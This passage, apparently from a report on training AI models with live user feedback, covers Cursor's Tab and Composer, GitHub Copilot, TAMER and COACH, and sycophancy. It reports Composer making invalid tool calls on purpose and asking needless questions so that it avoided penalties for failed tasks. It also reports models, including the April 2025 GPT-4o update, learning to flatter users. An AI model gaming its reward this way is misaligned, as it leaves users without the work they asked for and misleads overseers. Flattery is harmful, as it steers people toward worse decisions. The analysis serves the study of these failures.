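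The standard fix is importance weighting, which multiplies each sample by the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Here A gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and B gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which restores the correct +0.018. The company can only do this if it recorded the old probabilities.

The correction is right on average but can be very noisy. If the old policy took an action once in a thousand tries and the current policy takes it once in ten, each old example of that action gets a weight of 100. For text, the weight of a whole output is the product of its tokens' weights. When each of 200 tokens is 5% more likely under the new policy, the output's weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and one user's reaction can dominate a batch. PPO prevents this by clipping, so that a sample stops contributing to the update once its ratio has moved far enough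 from 1. Clipping reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a related problem with the KL penalty. A popular way of estimating it uses the probability ratio directly and becomes extremely noisy as the two policies diverge, so Cursor uses only the ratio's logarithm.

Weighting cannot supply information about actions that the old policy never took. It also corrects only for the model's choices, so even perfectly weighted feedback from last month can be out of date if users have since started a new kind of project or become stricter after getting used to better suggestions.

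Even data from the current checkpoint can be slightly off-policy. Composer 2 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. Tiny numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can send the same token through different sub-networks, so the two compute different probabilities for it. Cursor records which sub-networks were used during generation and reuses most of those choices in training.

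It is less certain how fresh the data must be. Lanchantin and colleagues found a small difference between refreshing the model at every update and at every tenth update. This suggests that a loop can work with somewhat old data, though their experiment involved no live users.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor's Tab predicts a programmer's next edit. It runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, and users accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 Jain reported over 400 million requests a day. Cursor took between an hour and a half and two hours to release a checkpoint and collect the feedback for another update. If requests arrived evenly through the day, about 25 to 33 million would arrive in that time, although many would lead to no visible suggestion.

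Much of the difficulty lies in knowing when to suggest nothing. A wrong suggestion distracts the user, and sometimes the code gives no clue to what the user intends. Cursor's simplified reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximises it will show suggestions above that threshold and show nothing below it. Rewards of 0.6 and −0.4 would set the threshold at 40%. The production reward also depends on the length of a suggestion and on jumps to other parts of the code.

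The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and filter its output. GitHub Copilot did this in 2022, according to an outside analysis that Jain cites. A small statistical model computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor preferred to change the suggestion model because that model already had a much richer representation of the code.

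The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both models received the same requests, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79 and accept about 25, while the number they rejected would fall from 75 to about 54. The gain was therefore almost entirely a reduction in rejected suggestions, which is what the reward was meant to achieve. Cursor gives no confidence intervals, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the two-hour cycle from that of the reward.

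### Cursor Composer

Composer does larger jobs, such as changing several files and running commands. Most of its training takes place in simulated sessions, but users are much harder to simulate than computers. Jackson and colleagues therefore added a loop that trains on real use. Each cycle collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint, converts users' reactions into rewards and updates all the weights. Cursor deploys the new checkpoint if it shows no significant regression on a set of tests, including CursorBench, which uses tasks from Cursor's engineers. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy.

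Cursor tested the results on Composer 1.5, among people who use Auto, a setting that leaves the choice of model to the editor.

| Measure | Change in the A/B test |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Latency here means Composer's response time. All three changes are in the right direction, but the first two are small. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users, the starting rates, the uncertainty, or how many cycles the improvement took.

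Cursor's agent, Composer, acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call, so those examples could never bring a negative reward. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Under the rewards used for Tab, attempting a task with a 10% chance of success would have an expected reward of −0.15, so making an invalid call, worth 0, would be the better choice. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

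The second loophole was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. This is good behaviour when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalised asking too many questions, and the share of responses with edits would have collapsed without intervention. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the share of edits, though the post doesn't specify what changed.

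In both cases the model learned to avoid attempting the task without being penalized. Tab's reward for making no suggestion is reasonably set to 0, because programmers often don't want one. That reasoning doesn't apply to an agent that has been asked to fix a bug.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make reward hacking more common but also harder to get away with, because real people want their work done, whereas in a simulation cheating only produces a higher score. They add that raising the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want. That is true, but the condition is hard to meet. Neither loophole would have existed if the reward had met it, and Cursor caught the second one by watching the rate of edits, which was not part of the reward. Meta's reward had also fallen short, since its chatbot earned more hearts by saying goodbye.

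### Slower loops at other companies

GitHub reached similar results much more slowly with Copilot, whose next edit suggestions do almost the same job as Tab. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month, but it shipped only three major updates in the feature's first year, in April, May and November. It tested nearly thirty candidates over the summer and found none strong enough to replace the May model. The reward in its reinforcement learning comes from a large reasoning model that grades suggestions, not from users. Users' complaints affect the model only when engineers act on them. For example, after programmers said that the model interrupted too much, the engineers added more training examples in which the right action was no edit.

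The last column below multiplies the first two changes to estimate how many suggestions users accepted in total.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor Tab, September | −21% | +28% | +1% |

Tab's result looks very similar to the results of GitHub's May and November releases, so an improvement of this kind and size doesn't require an hourly loop. The comparison doesn't show which method is better, because the two products started from different models.

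Other companies have disclosed less. Cognition, which makes the Windsurf editor, says that feedback from production drives successive training runs. In its example, engineers realised that the agent had no efficient tool for finding where code was defined, so they built one for both the product and the training environment and then retrained the model. The feedback therefore changed the model through engineers' decisions as well as through data. In July 2026 Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes as trained alongside Cursor. The training data included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", according to a Cursor post quoted in *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model* (So, 2026). This data covers users' interactions with code and tools, but training a large new model on stored interactions is closer to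 batch training than to a five-hour cycle. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August and renamed the product Grok Build at the end of November (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

The RLinf team has tried to make Tab's loop available to everyone. A modified plugin for an ordinary code editor sends each acceptance or rejection to the training software, which updates the model and returns the new weights. GRPO needs a group of suggestions for each request, but a user sees only one, so the team used a version of PPO without a value model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 4.5 to 6.9 on a ten-point scale, slightly above a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family that hadn't had this training. The team didn't have enough real users, so another language model gave the scores. The experiment shows that the software works and that a small model can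 learn to score higher with an automatic judge.

### How rare signals slow the loop

A company needs enough feedback to distinguish an improvement from chance, and the required amount depends heavily on how often people react. To compare two versions of a model on a yes-or-no signal, the number of observations needed for each version is roughly

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²,

where p is the base rate of the signal and δ is the difference to detect. The 16 comes from the usual statistical standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The following table uses a relative change of 10%, so δ is 0.05 when p is 50% and 0.0001 when p is 0.1%. The last column assumes that each version gives 100,000 answers a day.

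| Base rate | Example | Observations per version | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | A signal that half of all answers receive | 1,600 | 23 minutes |
| 25% | Code completions accepted at Tencent before Echo, approximately | 4,800 | 69 minutes |
| 0.6% | Thumb ratings in Google's Cider Chat | 265,000 | 2.7 days |
| 0.1% | Hearts on Meta AI | 1.6 million | 16 days |

For rare signals, the number of reactions matters more than the number of answers. Among 1.6 million answers with a heart rate of 0.1%, only about 1,600 carry a heart, and the rest add almost nothing to the comparison. Halving the effect δ quadruples the required n. If half of Composer's edits normally stay in the code, detecting a relative gain of 2.28% would take about 31,000 edits per version. The formula treats every observation as independent, so it underestimates n when a few heavy users supply much of the feedback.

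The same noise affects training. The policy gradient is an average over samples, and its random error shrinks with the square root of their number, so halving the error takes a batch four times as large. Jackson and colleagues say that even with on-policy data their objective is noisy and needs large batches to make progress. A company with few users therefore has to wait longer for each batch or accept updates that are mostly random error, and deploying faster doesn't change this.

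Fast loops favour frequent signals, but the most frequent ones, such as a press of the Tab key, often reveal the least about what users want. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that with a new completion model, the number of characters that users accepted and kept rose by 20%, while the acceptance rate rose by 12%. Measuring what users keep takes longer because they need time to delete what they don't want. Echo also waits, but the delay does less harm because Echo trains on the code that the user finally wrote, which remains a reasonable target even if an older checkpoint made the original suggestion.

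### Agents that work for hours

Longer tasks make feedback rarer. Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours. Suppose that 1,000 programmers each work an eight-hour day and judge every result they receive. They would make 48,000 judgements a day if they each received a result every ten minutes, but only 2,000 if they received one every four hours. Comparing two versions on a signal with a base rate of 50% takes 3,200 judgements in all, so the wait would grow from about half an hour to more than one and a half working days.

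Each of those judgements would be more informative. A user who receives a finished feature can see whether it runs, whether it does what they asked for and how much they have to redo, while a user judging a single edit has to guess where it is leading. According to the formula, the difference between a good and a bad model would have to show up about five times as clearly (the square root of 24) to make up for having 24 times fewer judgements. That seems a lot to ask, but it may be realistic for tasks that only a good model can finish.

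The feedback also arrives late, because users can't judge the result of a four-hour task until it ends. If a company released a checkpoint every five hours and these tasks began at random times, about 80% of them would still be running when the next checkpoint came out. Cursor already deals with a version of this problem in its simulated training. Its servers can switch to new weights mid-task, so the later steps come from a more recent model than the earlier ones.

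Feedback on a whole task gives little information about which step caused the result. Composer 2 works through long tasks by writing summaries for itself, and its training applies the final reward to every token, including the summaries. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), on another coding agent, lists sparse rewards and coarse credit assignment among the main obstacles to training on long tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, gives the example of an agent that calls a nonexistent tool, gets an error message and then makes hundreds of valid calls, so the mistake hardly affects the final reward.

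When Composer 2.5 makes a mistake during training, the training software inserts a short hint where it happened, such as a reminder of the available tools, and computes how the hint changes the probabilities of the model's next words. It then trains the model to move towards those probabilities without the hint. This correction applies only to that turn, while the ordinary reward still covers the whole task. The method is similar to SDPO, which takes its hint from the user's next message. Cursor constructs the hint itself, so it can correct faults that no user has mentioned, but it first has to know what to look for.

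### What a faster cycle leaves less time to check

Some checks take longer than five hours. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is the loss of certification, not the computing time. A released model has benchmark reports, integration tests, perhaps an outside body's approval, and a red-team review, in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. These all apply to one particular set of weights. A company that releases several checkpoints a day can rerun automated tests on each, but it can't repeat the red-team review every time.

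GitHub puts its candidates through automated tests, has engineers at GitHub and Microsoft use them in their daily work, and then tries the best ones on a small share of real requests. To be released, a GitHub candidate has to be better than the model in production, whereas a Composer checkpoint only has to show no significant regression. Composer's rule is much easier to satisfy, and repeated small losses can pass it. Suppose each checkpoint makes useful edits 1% less often than the last. If the rate starts at 50%, detecting one such drop would take about 160,000 observations per version, so a smaller test would usually miss it. After a week of five-hour cycles, about 33 in all, the rate would have fallen by 28%.

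Comparing every candidate with a fixed older checkpoint would catch this kind of drift if the right thing is measured. Slow effects are harder to catch, because an afternoon is too short to find out whether users come back next week, whether accepted code causes trouble a month later, or whether a chatbot becomes as flattering as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. A fast cycle lets a company ship a repair within hours of finding a fault, but users will already have been using the faulty version.

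## How can a system learn from a person who reacts while it is acting?

If a person takes half a second to press a button criticising a robot that chooses a movement 30 times a second, the robot has made another 15 choices by the time the signal arrives. It then needs a way to work out which choice the person meant. The same delay makes no difference to a loop that takes five hours, such as Cursor's. Researchers have studied the problem of delayed reactions mostly with simple games and robots, where a person can watch continuously and see the behaviour change within minutes.

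### TAMER: which action did the person mean?

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) presents TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a method designed for people who can judge behaviour but can't program it. The trainer watches the system and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. From these signals, TAMER learns a model Ĥ(s, a) of the reward the person would give for action a in situation s, and takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Ĥ is a reward model, but it learns from single reactions instead of preference pairs, while the system is acting.

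Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up future rewards, because an action's benefits may come much later. TAMER uses only the person's immediate reaction. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already thought about the consequences, so someone who sees a Tetris piece land in a bad place will disapprove without waiting for the game to end. TAMER therefore only has to assign credit to actions in the last second or so before the trainer's key press.

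TAMER assumes that each signal refers to one action and that the person's delay follows a known probability distribution f. If a step began tᵢ seconds before the signal and ended tᵢ₋₁ seconds before it, its credit is the probability that the delay fell between those two times:

cᵢ = ∫ f(x) dx, from tᵢ₋₁ to tᵢ.

Knox and Stone set f to zero for delays below 0.2 seconds, since people can't respond faster than that. Suppose the delay is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, each step lasts 0.3 seconds, and the signal arrives at the end of a step.

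| Step | Time before the signal | Part that falls between 0.2 and 0.8 s | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent | 0–0.3 s | 0.1 s | 0.1/0.6 = 1/6 |
| One earlier | 0.3–0.6 s | 0.3 s | 0.3/0.6 = 1/2 |
| Two earlier | 0.6–0.9 s | 0.2 s | 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 |

The model's prediction for the signal is the average of its predictions for the three steps, weighted by credit. If those predictions were 0.2, 0.5 and −0.4, the weighted average is 0.15. A signal of +1 then leaves an error of 0.85, and the update raises the predicted reward mainly for the step with half the credit. Knox and Stone accept that a signal won't always refer to one action, but expect the error to be small because neighbouring steps share the credit. However, a harmless action next to a bad one receives some of the negative feedback, until later feedback separates the two.

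In Tetris, TAMER placed less than one piece per second, so trainers could judge each placement separately. Nine people trained it, and after two practice runs their systems cleared an average of 66 lines per game by the third game. The automatic methods that Knox and Stone list had cleared five lines or fewer by then, though an abandoned version of one had reached about 42 before getting worse. Given thousands of games, the best automatic methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. TAMER could only reach the level that its trainers could teach, and most of them had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve its play further.

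Mountain Car, in which a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, was a better test of credit assignment because the system acted about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone assumed that feedback came 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after the action it was about, so the most recent step gets no credit and the three before it get 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8. With 19 trainers, TAMER did better on average than a standard algorithm for the first five attempts, and about equally well after that. The systems taught by the five worst trainers did somewhat worse than the algorithm.

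### COACH: feedback depends on how well the learner is doing

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) showed in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that people don't always react to the same action in the same way, which makes a model of human reward harder to learn. They asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing green squares. In the first two rounds, each worker's dog either walked straight through the green squares ("bad"), took a safe detour ("alright") or took the shortest safe route ("good"). In the third round, every dog took the detour. The workers rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50, and the table shows their ratings for the first step of the third round.

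| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Workers tended to praise the step if they had seen the dog do worse, and to criticise it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that feedback behaves like an advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where Q(s, a) is the long-run value of taking action a, and V(s) is the average value of what the learner currently does in that situation. Suppose that crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 5 and the shortest route 10. The detour then has an advantage of +5 for a dog that used to cross the squares and −5 for a dog that used to take the shortest route. This fits the top and bottom rows. For a dog that always took the detour, however, the advantage is 0, and those workers gave the lowest ratings of all. They may have been comparing the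 dog with the best route as well as with its past. The experiment is strong evidence that feedback depends on the learner's current policy, but weaker evidence that it equals the advantage.

COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) uses the feedback f directly to change the policy's parameters θ:

θ ← θ + α · f · ∇ log π(a|s),

where α is the size of the step. This is the same policy gradient that Cursor uses, with the person's feedback in place of the reward. If feedback really is an advantage, the person has already subtracted the average, so the algorithm doesn't need to.

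To deal with delay, COACH applies the feedback to an action from d steps earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a running sum of gradients that gradually fades, so that one signal can affect a longer stretch of behaviour:

e ← λe + ∇ log π(a|s) for the action d steps ago, then θ ← θ + α · f · e.

MacGlashan and colleagues used this version on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. They set d to 6 steps, or 0.2 seconds. For ordinary signals of +1 and −1, they set λ to 0.95, which halves an action's share of the credit about every 0.45 seconds. For a special signal of +4, they set λ to 0.9999, so the share takes almost four minutes to halve. The trainer could therefore reward either the last moment or nearly everything the robot had done in the session.

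With COACH, the robot learnt five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. With TAMER, it learnt only the three simplest. In one of TAMER's failures, the trainer had taught the robot to stay still near a ball by giving many quick rewards, which TAMER added together into one large signal. When the trainer later gave a single reward for staying still, it was smaller than the model had predicted, so it lowered the model's estimate for staying still and the robot drove off. Under COACH, any positive signal makes the behaviour more likely. However, the trainer was a co-author who used the strategies COACH was built for, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well ordinary users would do.

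COACH can also go wrong if the trainer gives another kind of feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, consider a trainer who rewards only the immediate result of each step. In their example, one path gives a reward of 10 at once, and the other gives 4 at once and 10 a step later. The discount factor γ sets how much value a reward loses for each step of delay, so the second path is worth 4 + 10γ and is better only if γ is above 0.6. COACH always behaves as if γ were 1. Shah and colleagues add the discount and prove that their version converges for immediate rewards, right-or-wrong labels and advantages. The proofs assume a perfectly consistent trainer.

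### Why people give less feedback over time

If feedback follows the advantage, it should fade as the learner improves. Suppose the right action is worth 10 and the wrong one 4. When the learner chooses the right action 10% of the time, its average is 4.6, so the right action has an advantage of 5.4. At 90%, the average is 9.4 and the advantage is only 0.6. The trainer then has less reason to comment on that action and can concentrate on what the learner still needs to improve.

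People may also give less feedback because they get tired. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier experiment by Knox and others in which the system was designed to perform worse whenever feedback became less frequent. People responded by giving more feedback, so tiredness alone can't explain the drop. They still reacted when there was something to correct. This isn't a good way to get more feedback, though, because it makes the system perform worse.

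TAMER and COACH both leave the system unchanged when the person gives no signal. This is sensible, because the person may be satisfied, distracted or gone. The amount of praise is a poor measure of quality, since a system may receive less praise as it improves.

Some researchers look for signals that take less effort to give. Li and colleagues filmed the faces of 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum as they trained a system to play a version of Super Mario. Reading expressions in real time was too difficult, so the system learned only from key presses during the visit. In later simulations, a system could learn from feedback that a model had predicted from the faces alone. The predictions were more accurate for visitors who had been told that their expressions would help train the system, because these visitors tended to exaggerate their expressions, which takes some effort.

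Brain signals may come sooner than a key press. According to Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, noticing an error produces a negative peak in the brain's electrical activity after 80 to 300 milliseconds and a positive one after 200 to 500. These peaks are hard to distinguish from other brain activity. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used feedback decoded from brain recordings as part of a reward. Of the three weights tested for this feedback, the heaviest gave the best results late in training, but a heavy weight makes sense only if the decoder is reliable.

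### Turning drifting ratings into preference pairs

Ratings from a trainer who becomes stricter cause problems for any reward model that treats all ratings as points on one scale. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used data from 50 people who each spent 25 minutes rating a system as it played three simple video games, about 21 hours in total. Ratings could be any value from −1 to 1. Ji and Chen found very different ratings for near-identical scenes from different times in a session.

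Their remedy is to compare ratings only within five-second windows. For example, exploring might earn 0.6 and standing still 0.2 at the start, but 0.1 and −0.5 ten minutes later. A model that predicts the raw numbers would learn that standing still early on was better than exploring later. Comparisons within each window rank exploring higher both times, because a change in the person's standard cancels out. Each window holds ten ratings, which make 45 preference pairs, and differences of less than 5% of the scale count as ties. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns from these pairs and continues to train the system for another 15 to 50 minutes after the person leaves.

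For the 15 people with the highest scores on cognitive tests, this method worked better than predicting the raw ratings in all three games. Across all 50 people, it did slightly worse in one game, so it can't make up for poor feedback. Ji and Chen got their best results by training a reward model for each person and combining all 50 models' predictions on every pair by vote. In two games, the vote worked better than a detailed reward written by experts. But everyone in these games wanted the same thing, such as finding the treasure. For matters of taste, a vote would replace the user's own preference with the average one.

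### Should the system ask for feedback or wait for it?

Asking people for feedback at fixed times produces more data than letting them react when they choose, but the extra answers may be less informative. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a virtual industrial workshop, where people sorted crates while a robot moved around them. Participants gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to show whether the robot was keeping enough distance. One group of 21 people was prompted after every third crate, and another group of 23 could react whenever they liked. Each session lasted at most 15 minutes.

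| | Prompted | At any time |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of ratings per person | 9.2 | 5.2 |
| Share of ratings that were positive | 93% | 78% |

Ratings that people gave at moments they chose were much closer than prompted ratings to how safe they later said they had felt. The team found no clear difference in mental effort. A prompt may arrive when the robot is behaving well, even if it came too close a minute earlier. Prompts also appeared just after the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged approval. However, some people may not volunteer feedback at all, and the analysis left out four who never did. The robot didn't learn during the experiment, so it is unclear whether the better-timed ratings would have improved its behavior.

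### Taking over the controls

A person who supervises a robot can also take over when it is about to make a mistake. An intervention shows both that something was wrong and what the person would do instead. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, objects that most methods use only part of this information, because they treat each intervention as either a penalty or a demonstration. His group's method, MILE, models the decision to step in. In simplified form,

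P(intervene) = Φ(Q(person's action) − Q(expected robot action) − c),

where c is the effort of intervening and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. People step in when they expect their own action to be better by more than the effort costs them.

A system can also use the formula to interpret silence. Suppose the robot's next action is equally likely to be fine, with no gap in value, or bad, with a gap of 2. If c is 1, the person intervenes 84% of the time when the action is bad and 16% of the time when it is fine. When the person does nothing, the chance that the action was fine rises from 50% to 84%. If c is 3, it rises only to 54%, because the person would usually let a bad action pass as well. Silence is therefore useful evidence only when the person is watching and can step in easily. Neither condition reliably holds when a user leaves no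 heart on a chatbot's message.

A person's intervention doesn't always improve on what the robot was doing. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in remote control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot stopped making progress, but their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. Copying every correction would therefore teach the robot many actions that were no better than its own. *Q-OIL* instead uses corrections as loose guidance, and *OHP-RL* (2026) also uses them to shape the policy's updates rather than as examples to imitate. Humanoid robots are harder to control, and *ROVE* (2026) points to evidence that a mismatch at the moment of takeover can make a robot's hand jump abruptly.

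Another approach is to automate some of the interventions. *UniIntervene* (2026) tested this on five tasks with a real robot arm. Compared with HIL-SERL, an established method that combines human corrections with reinforcement learning, it improved average success by 8.6% and reduced human interventions by 57%. The total human time may fall by less than 57%. If a person steers for one hour of a five-hour session, the steering would drop to 26 minutes, but someone who has to watch throughout would still spend five hours. Its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), measures the steps under human control, and a person can still override the robot for safety.

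### Streaming text, speech and video

None of these experiments used a model that streams text, speech or video to its audience, so the consequences for such models are inferred. Reaction delay causes the same problem for them. At 24 frames a second, a reaction delayed by 0.2 to 0.8 seconds refers to something roughly 5 to 19 frames back, which may be in the previous shot. In speech at 150 words a minute, the same delay covers only half a word to two words. But a listener often can't tell that a sentence is wrong until it ends, and the delay starts only when the mistake becomes noticeable.

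Text is harder because people don't read it at the speed it appears. Suppose a chatbot writes 40 words a second and the user reads four. After ten seconds, the chatbot has written 400 words and the user has reached the 40th, so a frown at that moment is a reaction to a word written nine seconds earlier. The gap keeps growing until the answer is finished. TAMER, which assumes a fixed distribution of delays, would therefore assign credit to the wrong words. The system would need to know where the user was reading, or show the text at reading speed.

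Even a complaint matched to the right moment may be hard to use. The wheeled robot chose between five actions, and a single action produced its behaviour at each moment. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and whether a word was a mistake can depend on the words that follow. A model that generates video frame by frame has a separate step for each frame, but many diffusion models refine all the frames of a clip together, so no single step produced the frame the viewer disliked. Knowing which frame was bad would then not show which part of the computation to change.

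The findings about people should transfer more easily than the algorithms. Users of a chatbot or video generator probably also judge it against what they have come to expect, so it may be safer to compare one person's reactions within a short period than across months. Interrupting a voice assistant resembles taking over from a robot but is more ambiguous, since the user may have heard a mistake or may already have the answer. To test these ideas, researchers would need to have people react while the output is still appearing and record what each person was reading, hearing or seeing at the time.

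## What goes wrong when a model is trained on its users' reactions?

A system can match a reaction to exactly the right word and still learn the wrong thing from it, because people sometimes like answers that don't help them. Someone who describes a quarrel with a friend may sincerely give a thumbs-up to an answer that puts all the blame on the friend, and then never make the apology that would have saved the friendship. Researchers call such answers sycophantic because they agree with or flatter users who need to be corrected. Sycophancy is hard to measure and penalise because agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic.

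### What pleases users and what helps them

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared advice from 11 language models with advice written by people. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than people did. One set of test cases came from a Reddit forum where strangers judge whether the poster was in the wrong. The team chose 2,000 posts where the verdict went against the poster, and the models took the poster's side in 51% of them on average.

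The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with either a sycophantic model or one that did not simply affirm them. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more eager to use it again. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the sycophantic answers scored 9% higher for quality. A company that trained on those ratings would reward the model that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

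Nobody could establish who had been right in the real conflicts, so the best evidence that sycophancy misled people comes from the other two experiments, in which participants imagined themselves in disputes that strangers had already judged against them. The effects there were larger. Changing the answer's tone, or telling participants that a person had written it, made no significant difference. All three experiments measured what people intended to do after a single exchange, but some harm takes longer to appear. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) looks at repeated conversations about personal dilemmas and reports the effect its title describes, which ratings given on the first day could not reflect.

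### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o made the model noticeably sycophantic at a time when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

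A small shift in weights can be enough to make training favor flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point more than a frank one on users' ratings and half a point less on the main reward. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the frank answer's combined score is 0.2 higher. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer's is 0.1 higher, although neither reward has changed.

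Before release, the update generally did well in automated tests of its behaviour, and a small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' approval over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was also a weak check because it measured thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and a model that has learnt to earn thumbs-ups should do well on such a test.

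The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The incident doesn't show that the thumbs reward was the main cause. OpenAI says only that each change may have played a part and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. It doesn't compare the update with and without the thumbs reward. Its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the shift to too much focus on short-term feedback. That account also says the company already used thumbs ratings to teach its models, so it is unclear what was new in April.

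Memory is another plausible contributor to sycophancy. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases, though not in general. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues later tested 14 models in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). They found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, an increase that required no training on feedback.

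### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Training can turn even a mild human preference for agreement into a model that agrees almost every time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens, starting from the same exact solution that underlies DPO, which weights each answer by exp(r/β), where r is its reward. Suppose that a model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time, and that agreeing answers always get a reward 0.5 higher than correcting ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, people would choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time. If β, the penalty for drifting from the original model, is 1, the model's rate of agreement rises from 20% to 29%. If β is 0.1, it rises to 97%.

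In general, the change in the rate of agreement is

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z,

where p is the original rate, m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among agreeing and correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. If the model almost never agrees with a false belief to begin with, p is close to 0 and there is little to amplify. And because the exponential gives so much weight to high scores, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can push the rate up even when the typical agreeing answer scores below the typical correction.

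Under the same formula, preference training can also reduce sycophancy when corrections score higher than agreement. Shapira and colleagues measured how often each case occurs by adding a user's mistaken belief, or a challenge to the model's answer, to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts as the number of candidates grew, and less common on the rest.

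*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) also found mixed results when it tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Of the nine model-benchmark comparisons, the preference stage raised sycophancy in four, by 4.2 percentage points on average, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training.

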